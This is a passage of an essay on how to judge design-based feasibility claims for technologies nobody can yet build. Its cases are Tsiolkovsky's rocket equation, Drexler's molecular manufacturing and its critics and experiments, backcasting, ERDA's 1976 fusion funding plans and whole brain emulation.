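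His treatment of pumps was weaker. He argued that the tanks could be light because the liquids would flow freely from them into the tube. But a liquid doesn't flow freely into a chamber full of high-pressure gas, so a rocket needs either strong, heavy tanks or powerful pumps. The V2's engineers had to build a pump driven by a steam turbine.

These omissions did not invalidate the argument, mainly because the missing parts would add weight and the equation shows how much weight a rocket can carry. If guidance and cooling add a tonne to the upper stage of the two-stage rocket above, the payload falls from 6 tonnes to 5. Cost strongly affects whether anyone will build a rocket, but not whether it can fly.

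He also repeated a report that iron becomes dozens of times stronger at the temperature of liquid air. The report turned out to be false, but none of his speeds depended on it. When a critic pointed out the error, he replied that he wouldn't insist on the claim, and that the tube would never get that cold anyway. He mentioned a hope that undiscovered light elements might release far more energy than hydrogen, but said that for the time being nobody could count on more than 5,700 metres per second.

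Still, he could not show in 1903 that anyone could make tanks and engines light enough, so by a strict standard he had not yet established a lower bound. But he had turned a vague question about reaching space into one that metalworkers could answer, namely whether they could build a rocket that was mostly propellant.

### Drexler's rules for designs that nobody can test

Eric Drexler tried to set a standard for this kind of work in Appendix A of *Nanosystems* (1992), his book on molecular manufacturing, a proposed way to make objects using machines that position reactive molecules precisely. The book grew out of his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (Drexler, 1991). He calls the work "theoretical applied science", and its rules have to catch the errors that a prototype would normally expose.

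The most basic rule is to reject any device that would break a physical law. Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, quotes the appendix's example that analysts can dismiss every machine that violates the second law of thermodynamics. They needn't find the faulty part, so a clever or complicated mechanism can't mislead them.

Drexler also rejects devices that need materials stronger than those known or described by accepted physical models. This stops a designer from solving a hard problem by inventing a convenient substance. The wording about models leaves some room for error. A perfect carbon nanotube is enormously strong in models, but missing atoms weaken real ones. An engineer designing a cable to reach from the ground into space could follow the rule as worded by assuming perfect tubes, and the cable would still snap, so the model has to include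 the defects.

Wide margins protect against errors that the designer expects but can't measure. If the exhaust of the 100-tonne hydrogen rocket turns out to be 10 per cent slower than planned, the payload of the two-stage version falls from 6 tonnes to 4. The payload of a single-stage version, with a lighter structure that weighs 10 per cent as much as the propellant, falls from 3 tonnes to about 240 kilograms. Both designs work on paper, but only the two-stage rocket could still carry a payload if the error were slightly larger. Exploratory designers can use generous margins because they have no customers who would object to a heavy or slow product.

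Designers should also choose parts that are easy to analyse, even if those parts are harder to make. A stiff, simple part has fewer ways to bend, vibrate or react, so a model of it is less likely to leave out something important. Ordinary engineers often choose parts that are easier to make but harder to analyse, since they can build and test them.

The last rule is to claim only a lower bound on performance. A designer can then use a pessimistic figure wherever the evidence is uncertain, and the conclusion that people can do at least this well will still hold. Finding the best possible performance would require accurate numbers throughout. Tsiolkovsky broke this rule by assuming too high an exhaust speed, which made his mass ratios too low.

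### How likely assumptions combine

Even a designer who follows all these rules can leave something out. Suppose a machine needs all 20 of its parts to work, and the designer is 95 per cent sure that each one will. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 20 work is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. A reader could therefore find every part convincing and still have good reason to think the machine would fail.

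Alternative designs solve much of this problem. Suppose the designer is only 80 per cent sure of any one design for a part, but has three independent designs for each part. The chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. The chance that every one of the 20 parts has at least one working design is then about 85 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent with only one design for each.

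Drexler calls this confidence from "uncertainty" in a heading of his appendix. Engineers with three rival designs for a pump can be confident of having a pump without knowing which design they will use, because all three may work, whereas at least two of three rival physical theories of the same fact must be wrong. Tsiolkovsky did not depend on a single fuel, since he noted that oil or acetylene could replace hydrogen. Liquid hydrogen proved hard to store, and the rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 burned kerosene. By the same arithmetic as before, a two-stage kerosene rocket of 100 tonnes can put about one tonne into orbit.

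But the alternatives have to be independent. If all three designs for every part rely on the same model of friction, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong, the 85 per cent drops to about 77. Adding more designs that rely on that model would help a little, but could not raise the chance above 90 per cent.

Parts that work on their own can also fail when combined. Twenty parts make 190 pairs, and if each pair has a 0.5 per cent chance of a fatal interaction, the chance that there is none is only about 39 per cent. Rocket engineers met such an interaction in the 1960s. Small changes in an engine's thrust shook the rocket, the shaking changed the pressure in the propellant pipes, and the pressure changed the thrust again. The vibration could grow until it damaged the vehicle, even though the engine, pipes and frame each worked as intended. Engineers largely fixed the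 problem by adding small gas-filled chambers to the pipes to absorb the changes in pressure. So if an overlooked interaction makes one design fail, that doesn't show that every design of its kind would fail.

These numbers bear on who has the burden of proof. Chris Phoenix, former director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argues that scientists should check a design like Drexler's for specific errors. If they find none, he says, they should admit that they don't know whether it works, and it is improper to declare it impossible. He is right that a general feeling of doubt doesn't refute a calculation. But a critic can reasonably think that a long chain of untested steps will probably fail somewhere, without being able to say where. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, takes a middle position on Drexler's book and finds that the mathematics works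 well enough to be interesting but that researchers have published only a handful of relevant experiments.

### A working product and a path to it

A design can be sound even if nobody has a way to make it. For example, an engineer can show that a finished stone arch will stand, because each stone presses against its neighbours. But half an arch falls down, so builders need a wooden frame to hold the stones until the last one is in place. They can't work out how to build that frame from calculations about the finished arch.

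The path to building Tsiolkovsky's rocket was fairly easy. Engineers could build small, poor rockets with ordinary metalworking tools, then test and improve each one. Some products need tools that don't exist yet, and making those tools may require others that don't exist either. The path to such a product is then another chain of assumptions. Preferring parts that are easy to analyse can make this chain longer, because those parts may be very hard to make.

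Drexler treats what could be built separately from how to get there. Thirteen of the book's sixteen chapters cover the physics, components and systems of molecular manufacturing, and the last two cover how to develop it. In the final chapter, he uses backward chaining, a form of backcasting. He starts from the finished system and asks what simpler system could build it, then what could build that, until he reaches something close to present chemistry. Each step back allows softer materials and smaller, simpler machines.

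Alternative paths also help, because a blocked path rules out the product only if there is no other. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy describes "soft" paths to molecular manufacturing, in which molecules such as DNA assemble themselves in liquid, and "hard" ones, in which microscopes pick up atoms and place them one at a time. Researchers disagree about which is more promising, and Drexler is among those who favour the soft ones. Each stage also needs funding. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* warns that an economically viable system would probably take longer to develop than the three to five years private investors usually look ahead.

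A reader can therefore accept that the product could be built and still expect a very long wait. The economist Robin Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, thought little in Drexler's book was likely to be very wrong and agreed that physical law allows the technology. But he pointed out that the physics is equally consistent with steady progress for a few more centuries and with progress ten times slower that lasts for millennia. He guessed one to three centuries, because he thought the field had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in the previous 27 years.

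## Why is the design for molecular manufacturing still disputed?

*Nanosystems* is probably the fullest attempt to show on paper that people could build a technology they don't yet have the tools to make. Critics have had more than thirty years to look for a fatal error. When Open Philanthropy looked into the subject, it knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation of the technology's feasibility.

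### What the book claims

Drexler's machines would build things by mechanosynthesis, pressing a reactive molecule against a chosen spot so that a chemical bond forms there. He opens by claiming, among other things, that the machines could position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, which is less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms, and that each device would carry out more than a million operations a second. A system of these devices would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), and a production system could double its own capital stock in the same time.

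These figures are at least consistent with each other. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A device that places one atom per operation places 10 billion in 10,000 seconds, so the job needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) gives the mass of Drexler's positioning arm as about 10⁻¹⁹ kilograms, so the arms together would weigh about half a gram. This estimate leaves out their bases, power supply and controls, and assumes that one arm can work as fast and as accurately as Drexler says.

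### How far heat would shake the arm

Heat makes every small object shake. If the tip of an arm shook by as much as the distance between two atoms, it would often put its load in the wrong place. Drexler devoted a chapter to this problem.

Drexler's proposed robotic arm is roughly a cylinder, 35 nanometres across and up to 100 nanometres long, made of about 4 million atoms. Rotating shafts extend it and turn its joints, and tools travel to the tip through a central channel. Freitas gives its stiffness as about 25 newtons per metre, so a push of one nanonewton moves the tip by 0.04 nanometres.

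For small movements the arm acts like a spring. Moving the tip a distance x from its resting place takes an energy of ½kₛx², where kₛ is the stiffness. At a temperature T, heat supplies an average of ½kT to this kind of motion, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Setting the two equal gives the typical displacement

σ = √(kT / kₛ)

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, kT is about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing by 25 and taking the square root gives about 0.013 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the error Drexler allows. The displacements follow a bell curve, so the chance that the tip is more than 0.1 nanometres off along a given line at a given moment is about 2 in 10¹⁴.

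That chance is very sensitive to stiffness. If a springy tool at the end of the arm lowers the total stiffness to 5 newtons per metre, the typical displacement rises only to 0.029 nanometres, but the chance of an error larger than 0.1 nanometres rises to about 1 in 1,600. At a million operations a second, the arm would misplace about 600 molecules a second. Thin parts are the main danger. For diamond-like rods 10 nanometres long, Freitas gives a thermal displacement of 0.01 nanometres if the rod is 1 nanometre wide and 0.10 nanometres if it is 0.3 nanometres wide.

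A designer who finds that an arm shakes too much can make it bigger or colder. Stiffness grows roughly in proportion to size, so doubling every dimension would reduce the shaking by about 30 per cent. By the same calculation, cooling the arm from 310 kelvin to 4 would reduce it by a factor of almost nine.

The formula is standard physics, but the stiffness is less certain. The contents list of *Nanosystems* describes the arm as a "bounded-continuum" design, which means that Drexler modelled its parts as smooth elastic solids with corrections at their surfaces, rather than modelling all 4 million atoms. The calculation also doesn't show whether a molecule that arrives in the right place will react in the right way, which was the subject of the best-known attack on the book.

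### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines were impossible. He reasoned that a chemical reaction involves several neighbouring atoms as well as the one being moved, so a machine would need a manipulator for each of them. In Rintamaki's account, Smalley said that there wasn't enough room for the ten or so atoms required (the "fat fingers" problem), and that atoms would stick to the manipulators carrying them (the "sticky fingers" problem).

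Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers. In his scheme, a tool holds one reactive molecule by a chemical bond and pushes it against the workpiece, whose structure keeps the neighbouring atoms in place. He said about three atoms had to meet at the reaction site, and he cited published experiments in which researchers had positioned single atoms. This is a good answer to the fat fingers problem, because Smalley's objection applied to a machine that Drexler had not proposed.

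Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection, that a tool may not release its cargo, is harder to dismiss. When a tool pulls back, the weakest bond in the chain usually breaks, so the tool's bond to the cargo has to be weaker than both the cargo's new bond to the workpiece and the bonds holding the workpiece together. No general law prevents this, so Smalley had not shown that it was impossible, but somebody still has to find a suitable tool for every reaction.

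The two men argued in print again in December 2003, when *Chemical & Engineering News* published *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003). Smalley now argued that controlled synthesis needs water, as it does in living cells. Drexler replied that his factories would use neither enzymes nor solvents. In a June 2004 letter, included in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he wrote that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion but of none who would endorse the argument about water. He could have made a stronger reply by citing an experiment from earlier in 2003, in which a Japanese group used a microscope probe to pick up single silicon atoms and put them down again in a vacuum, without water.

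Smalley's mistakes did not strengthen the case for Drexler's design, which could still fail for other reasons. Some observers nevertheless concluded that Drexler had won. The New Atlantis (2004) wrote that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against his version of nanotechnology.

### Better-informed objections

Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, has read *Nanosystems* closely and takes a more moderate view. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he writes that the book contains no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it, and that its proposals don't obviously break physical laws. He also accepts that machines can work at the scale of single molecules, because living cells are full of them.

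Jones's first reason for doubt is that cells are built on different principles from Drexler's machines. A cube 10 nanometres wide has a million times more surface for its volume than a cube one centimetre wide, so forces between surfaces that a mechanical engineer can ignore become very strong. Surrounding molecules also constantly jostle the parts (Brownian motion). Proteins use both effects to fold and to find their partners, but Drexler's gears and bearings, which are scaled-down versions of ordinary machinery, have to work in spite of them. Jones expects the most trouble in devices meant for everyday conditions rather than a very cold vacuum.

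Drexler's defenders reply that the book deals with this. The arm is sealed so that nothing from outside can get in, and the calculation above already allows for the arm's own shaking. Rintamaki thinks *Nanosystems* gives very rigorous answers to Jones's doubts about positional uncertainty, mechanosynthesis and error correction. A reader can accept those answers and still share Jones's worry that many vital components remain "black boxes". Drexler specifies what these components do but not how they work, so critics can't check their mechanisms for mistakes.

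Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves atoms with scanning probes, made a related objection in the comments under Jones's post. Chris Phoenix had written there that for many applications the choice of chemistry matters less than the ability to do engineering design. Moriarty replied that the individual reactions are the machine language of the whole technology. He expected every proposed material to have surface physics problems like those he had found in one scheme for building diamond. For example, atoms at a freshly exposed surface often shift into a new arrangement, so they may no longer be where the design needs them for the next step.

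Jones still finds it unclear how anyone would get from soft, protein-like machines to hard, diamond-like ones. He also thinks an engineer should compare the finished product with whatever other technologies exist by then, many decades from now, and doubts it would compare well. That is a reason to expect that nobody will build the machines, but it doesn't affect whether they would work.

Robin Hanson accepts the physics but objects to what Drexler infers from it about timing. If a factory can double its capacity in less than three hours, a one-kilogram factory could grow to a thousand tonnes in 20 doublings, or under two and a half days, given enough materials and energy. But the doubling time describes a finished factory, so we can't infer from it how long people will take to build the first one, or that the technology will arrive suddenly. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares this with jet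 planes, which can circle the world quickly, though that never meant the first nation with any industry could take over the world.

### What the 2006 review accepted

The US Congress asked for an official opinion, and the National Research Council gave one in 2006 in its first three-yearly review of the country's nanotechnology programme. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of the four relevant pages, the committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations. The committee found his work hard to evaluate because it was neither conventional science, which seeks new knowledge, nor conventional engineering, which designs things that people can build more or less immediately.

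The committee accepted that people can do such calculations, but not that the results reliably predict how a factory would perform. It listed four things nobody could yet predict with confidence: the range of reactions such systems could eventually perform, their error rates, their speed and their thermodynamic efficiency. Most of Drexler's headline figures depend on at least one of these. For example, his figure of a million operations a second is a claim about speed, and an arm that fast would be of little use if too many of its operations went wrong.

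Drexler claims only a lower bound, so he could fairly object that the committee was answering a different question. But a lower bound on a factory's output still requires an upper limit on its error rate, and the committee did not think calculation alone could establish one. It recommended funding experiments to link the abstract models to real systems. This seems right, because a laboratory can measure the uncertain quantities one reaction at a time.

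The Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy points out that the relevant pages cite very few sources and seem to address Drexler's earlier, looser idea of tiny mobile assemblers, so it is unclear how far the criticism applies to the factories in *Nanosystems*.

### What experimenters have done

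In 1990 Don Eigler's group at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface, cooled to 4 kelvin. Xenon barely reacts with anything, so the atoms only rested on the metal. The experiment positioned atoms precisely but didn't build anything with chemical bonds. The Japanese work of 2003 did involve bonds, and Rintamaki counts it as proof that Drexler's kind of mechanosynthesis is possible. Moriarty, applying a stricter standard, said some 15 years after the IBM experiment that nobody had demonstrated a single mechanosynthetic step as *Nanosystems* outlines it, and that he didn't know of any group trying to.

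At least one group, CBN Nano Technologies, has now tried. The Ottawa company, which hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing, released three papers between December 2025 and June 2026. Their authors include Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* and have long favoured going straight to diamond-like structures.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally brings a sharp metal tip close to a surface and measures the tiny current that flows between them. Experimenters rarely know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, which makes the tip's chemistry unpredictable. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed this arrangement in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. Their probe is a silicon chip with an atomically flat top, and tall molecules of known structure stand on the surface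 opposite it. Each molecule acts as a tip that images the chip, and the product is built on the chip.

The molecule is a rigid cage with three legs and, on top, two carbon atoms capped by an iodine atom. The experimenters first raise the voltage to knock off the iodine, which leaves the carbon pair very reactive. They line it up with the chosen atom on the chip, set the voltage to zero so that no current can drive the reaction, bring the two together and pull them apart. Then they take an image, and if nothing has changed, they repeat the approach 0.05 nanometres deeper. In the first paper, the tool removed a single hydrogen atom from the chip in 27 of 28 trials.

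Adding atoms proved harder, for much the same reason Smalley had given. The tool holds its pair of carbon atoms by a bond to a germanium atom. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) calculate that this bond has an energy of 5.21 electronvolts, compared with 5.18 for the new bond between carbon and silicon. That difference is too small to predict reliably from theory which bond will break. On bare silicon, the tool left its carbon behind in only 54 per cent of trials. In many of the others, it kept the carbon and pulled a silicon atom out of the chip.

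The company found ways round this for both adding and removing atoms. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) coated the chip with hydrogen and removed only the two hydrogen atoms where the carbon was to go, which raised the success rate to 93 per cent. To remove silicon, Blue and colleagues replaced the germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool took out a silicon atom every time and never left its carbon behind.

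| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Add a carbon pair to bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Add a carbon pair at a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Add a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair in the same way | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool, at 4 kelvin | 63 of 63 | 100% |
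| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool, at 77 kelvin | 100 of 100 | 100% |

Sticky fingers are a real problem, but chemists can solve it for particular reactions by changing the tool or preparing the site. Moriarty was also right to worry about surfaces. When the experimenters removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind rearranged into a new pair, even at 4 kelvin.

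The structures are still tiny. The largest carbon pattern that Cowie and colleagues report is an X made of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. Making two four-atom chains side by side requires all four additions at prepared sites in the table to succeed. Multiplying their success rates gives about a 70 per cent chance. Drexler's arm has about 4 million atoms. Building something that size two atoms at a time would take 2 million steps, and an even chance of making no mistakes would require an error rate of about one in 3 million. The error rate for adding a carbon pair at a prepared site is about one in 15. Even 100 successes in 100 attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 per cent.

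A large machine might tolerate some misplaced atoms, and builders don't have to get every step right the first time if they can repair mistakes. Blue and colleagues used another tool to remove a stray silicon atom, but nobody has measured how well such repairs would work over thousands of steps.

None of the three papers reports a piece of diamond, a moving part or an operation at room temperature. The experimenters also take images between attempts, which makes the process far slower than a million operations a second. Rintamaki's milestones on the way to Drexler's factories include a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see, none of which has been built yet. The evidence is also not as independent as one would like, because all three papers are preprints from a single company, which has filed patents on parts of the work. Blue and colleagues treat the underlying data as company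 property, though academics may ask to see more of it.

### Does a lack of refutation count as evidence?

The failure to find a fatal error in the design is some evidence that it has none, but how strong that evidence is depends on how hard people have looked. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that the design is as likely as not to contain a fatal error. If expert critics would have found such an error 80 per cent of the time, their failure to find one should lower the reader's estimate to about 17 per cent. If they would have found it only 20 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall to about 44 per cent.

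For *Nanosystems* the second case is closer to the truth. Moriarty thought that he and Jones were among a fairly small minority of physicists who had read the book, and that most of his colleagues in nanoscience knew little of Drexler's work beyond the scare about runaway replicators. He and Jones found no obvious flaw, which is stronger evidence than the lack of objections from people who never read it. But their reading supports the calculations Drexler carried out, such as the one for the arm, much more than the parts he left as black boxes.

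Both sides of the dispute have a burden of proof. Smalley called the design impossible, so he had to show why, and the arguments he gave failed. But someone who says that people could build a complete factory also has to argue for it, and the argument has to cover every part the factory needs. A reader who accepts neither claim doesn't have to prove anything, and the National Research Council took roughly this position.

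People also disagree about why progress has been so slow. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that work had stalled because scientists could not agree on whether the goal was feasible or how to reach it. Jones mainly blamed the difficulty of the science, though he admitted that ambitious and uncertain projects struggle to get funding. In 2015 the US government budgeted more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology, but none of its programmes focused on atomically precise manufacturing. Decades without a working machine are weak evidence that it is impossible, because so few people were trying to build one.

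*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* uses the example of Charles Babbage to argue that people can neglect a feasible machine for a very long time. By 1834 Babbage had detailed plans for a programmable mechanical computer. In 1878 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science declined to recommend building it because the design was incomplete and nobody knew what it would cost or whether practical problems would stop it working. Konrad Zuse built a programmable computer in 1941 out of electrical relays, switches that were already common in 1850s telegraphs. Freitas and Merkle conclude that someone could have built a computer almost a century earlier, and that nobody can judge how hard a machine is to build until at least one worked design exists.

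Babbage's engine shows that neglect can cause a long delay, but not that it has delayed molecular manufacturing. The committee of 1878 was not unreasonable, since its complaints about the engine were much like Jones's complaints about Drexler's factories. The Ottawa results suggest more directly that lack of effort accounted for at least part of the delay. They came about twenty years after Moriarty complained that nobody had demonstrated the basic steps, and several of those steps succeeded once a funded team worked on them. Nobody has yet made a comparable effort to build a motor or an assembler this way, so we can't infer much from their absence about whether they are merely difficult or impossible to build.

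## How does the amount of research effort enter the argument?

An effort-conditional claim is about how much money, labour or time a project would need, not whether anyone will supply it. For example, the claim that twenty years and $15 billion would produce a fusion power station could be true even if no government ever funds one.

The amount of research effort is hard to estimate because research includes dead ends. An engineer can estimate the cost of a finished reactor by counting parts such as magnets and pumps, but an estimate for the research leading to that reactor also has to include failed experiments and rejected designs.

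### Working back from a chosen future

In the 1970s many energy forecasters assumed that demand would keep growing as it had and asked how to meet it. Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, instead described a future with low energy use and worked out how to get there. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named this kind of study in *Energy backcasting* (1982). As Geurs and van Wee quote him, the backcaster asks how people can attain a desirable future rather than which future is likely.

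*Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed backcasting for changes over 20 to 100 years. *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) lists Robinson's steps. Here they are applied to an invented country that wants to heat its homes without gas by 2050.

1. Determine the objectives. The government wants to know whether it can reach the target and which policies it would need.
2. Specify goals, constraints and targets. No home has a gas boiler in 2050, and nobody has to scrap one that still works.
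3. Describe the present system. The country has 10 million gas boilers, which last 15 years each, and 6,000 people trained to fit heat pumps.
4. Specify the exogenous variables, meaning those the study takes from outside, such as population and the price of electricity.
5. Undertake the scenario analysis. Shops must sell the last boiler in 2035. From then on about 670,000 homes a year need a heat pump. If one fitter installs 40 a year, the country needs about 17,000 fitters, and with a three-year course the extra 11,000 must start training by 2032.
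6. Undertake the impact analysis. The analysts work out what all this does to household bills and the electricity grid, and go back to an earlier step if the result is unacceptable.

The analysts have worked out that 11,000 people must enrol to meet the target, but they haven't predicted that this many will. If the colleges can't train that many, the government has to move the date or let people scrap working boilers.

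A technology roadmap usually starts from what engineers can do today and lists in order the research, test facilities and decisions that should lead to a chosen product. Its authors mostly take the product for granted. A backcaster starts from how people want to live, and may conclude that better insulation or a change in the law would do more than a new machine. Kishita and colleagues treat roadmapping and backcasting as separate tools that people often use together. In Höjer's version of backcasting, analysts first check whether the goal can be reached without changing the structure of society, in which case ordinary planning is enough.

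### Five ways to pay for fusion

One of the most detailed claims on record about what a given amount of research effort would achieve concerns nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The fuel must be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles, which magnetic fields can keep away from the reactor walls. In July 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) published a plan for getting from laboratory experiments to a demonstration power station. Stephen Dean, a physicist at the agency, chaired the task force that worked on it.

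ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) gives no single date, because others would decide how badly the country needed fusion and how much to spend on it. It describes five paths, called Logics, each with its own level of funding.

| Path | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I, level of effort | Arbitrary, for basic understanding | Perhaps never | None given | None given |
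| Logic II, moderately expanding | New projects wait for money | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $580 million |
| Logic III, aggressive | Ample within reason | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $740 million |
| Logic IV, accelerated | Money is a secondary limit | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $920 million |
| Logic V, maximum effective effort | All reasonable requests met at once | 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1,550 million |

The totals run from 1978 until the reactor starts and are in 1978 dollars. Dividing them by the number of years gives the averages.

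Moving from Logic II to Logic IV brings the reactor forward by twelve years and saves money, because the laboratories have fewer years of running costs. Logic V brings it forward by only three more years and costs another $5.4 billion, because it nearly doubles construction spending.

Under Logic III, the reference case, the country would build a test reactor between 1979 and 1985, an experimental power reactor between 1985 and 1991, and the demonstration reactor between 1991 and 1998. The planners reached this sequence partly by what they called roll-back planning, which is close to backcasting. They defined the demonstration reactor, listed 21 things it would need (from superconducting magnets to routine maintenance), and set four grades of test for each, from early trials to full-scale prototypes. Then they justified each large facility by the tests it would provide.

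They also said in advance what would count as a setback. In 1979 they would rate the physics and engineering of the leading design, the tokamak, as good, fair or poor. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber that Soviet scientists had developed. On the pessimistic version of Logic III, the demonstration reactor would slip to 2005. Poor results would stop the sequence until a reassessment in 1982. An effort-conditional claim is much easier to test when it includes criteria like these, because readers can check it before all the money is spent.

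### What the country spent instead

In 1980 Congress passed a law calling for a fusion demonstration plant around the end of the century, after 20 years of work costing $20 billion. According to Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, the energy crisis was ending as President Carter signed the law, and the government never carried it out. The United States finished the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, which was already under way, but built none of the major facilities that were supposed to follow.

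Logic III called for a 1986 budget of $794 million in 1978 dollars. The Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress, put the actual 1986 budget at $361.5 million. Adjusted for inflation, that was about 30 per cent of the planned amount. In 1997 the budget was $225 million, or roughly 15 per cent.

Later panels made new conditional claims, which politicians also left untested. In 1990 a panel recommended 2025 as the date for a demonstration plant, with yearly budgets doubling to $620 million by 1996. In 1995 presidential advisers again found 2025 reasonable if the funds were available, but the American Institute of Physics reported that they also warned the money would probably not come. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* records that Congress then gave the programme 40 per cent less than the Department of Energy had requested.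 Soon afterwards the department's advisers described a restructured programme, very close to Logic I, that had no date for a demonstration plant.

ERDA's date of 1998 for a fusion reactor depended on a budget the programme never received, so the lack of a reactor neither refutes nor supports the plan. People who joke that fusion is always thirty years away tend to ignore that condition and treat 1998 as a failed forecast. Enthusiasts who say the country chose never to have fusion assume that the money would have worked, which was never tested.

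The shortage of money may be weak evidence about the science, since Congress might have paid more for better results. Logic III assumed that funding would increase only as long as progress was evident. But funding fell for other energy research too, which suggests that politics and the price of oil mattered more than the results of tokamak experiments.

### Was the plan too optimistic?

In 1979 GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, thought the Department of Energy was overselling fusion. It found that the department's budget documents were optimistic but did not effectively state that fusion was a long-term option of unknown commercial potential.

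The physics has been partly tested, because scientists did build the Princeton machine and a large European one. By the mid-1990s these machines had produced more than 10 megawatts of fusion power, though they were designed to sustain it for only a few seconds. The planners had said they did not know how well a plasma would hold its heat as it became larger and hotter. Early results were discouraging because heating a plasma harder made it lose energy faster. In 1982 a German group found a way to run a tokamak that roughly doubled how long the plasma held its energy.

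According to *Commentaries on Criticisms*, a later defence of the field, better control of the plasma then halved the projected cost of electricity from tokamaks, to about 50 per cent more than that from advanced fission reactors. The projected cost had therefore been about three times that of fission, whereas ERDA had wanted power at a competitive price.

The planners also seem to have underestimated the size of the job. They expected a power reactor to need a plasma current of about 10 million amperes. Engineers designed ITER, the international test reactor under construction in France, for 15 million amperes, even though it will not generate electricity. ERDA budgeted $1.2 billion to build the demonstration reactor, or very roughly $5 billion in today's money. Cost estimates for ITER are several times higher, partly because so many countries share the work.

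So the Logic III budget probably wouldn't have produced a demonstration reactor by 1998. It's much harder to say how late the reactor would have been, because a well-funded programme would have found these problems sooner and had more money to deal with them.

### Splitting up the emulation of a brain

Whole brain emulation means running a computer model of a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom divided the goal into three capabilities. The first is scanning, in which technicians preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and image them finely enough to follow every nerve fibre. The second is interpretation, which turns the images into a model by tracing the fibres, finding the connections (synapses) and estimating how each one behaves. The third is simulation, in which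 a computer runs the model along with a simulated body and surroundings for the brain to control.

The difficulty depends on how much detail matters. Nobody knew, so Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from a model of large functional modules down to the quantum behaviour of molecules. By their estimate, simulating a human brain in real time as a network of simple spiking neurons takes about 10¹⁸ operations a second. Modelling the electrical behaviour of each part of each neuron takes 10²², and adding the cell's chemistry takes 10²⁵. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ in 2022, which is fast enough if simple neurons are sufficient, but the next level of detail requires 10,000 times as much computing power.

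*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since then. It lists three capabilities that differ from Sandberg and Bostrom's three: recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and modelling. Sandberg and Bostrom had hoped to infer much of a neuron's behaviour from its appearance in a scan, whereas the newer list gives measurements of living brains an equal place.

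| Requirement | Where it stood in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mapping the wiring | Complete for a roundworm and an adult fruit fly. Cost per neuron was about $16,000 in 1986 and is heading toward $1 by 2030 |
| Recording activity | No animal's whole brain recorded at the resolution of single neurons |
| Turning data into a model | Good on connections, with little checking against behaviour |
| Computing power | No longer the main barrier |

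The roundworm *C. elegans* shows why recording matters. At $16,000 for each of its 302 neurons, the wiring map of 1986 cost about $5 million. Researchers have had the map for forty years and still can't reproduce the animal's behaviour from it, partly because it doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. According to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025), the researcher David Dalrymple set out to measure this in living worms, using light to control individual neurons. In 2011 he wrote that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020. His forecast was wrong, but he abandoned the project, so its failure is poor evidence about what a sustained effort would have achieved.

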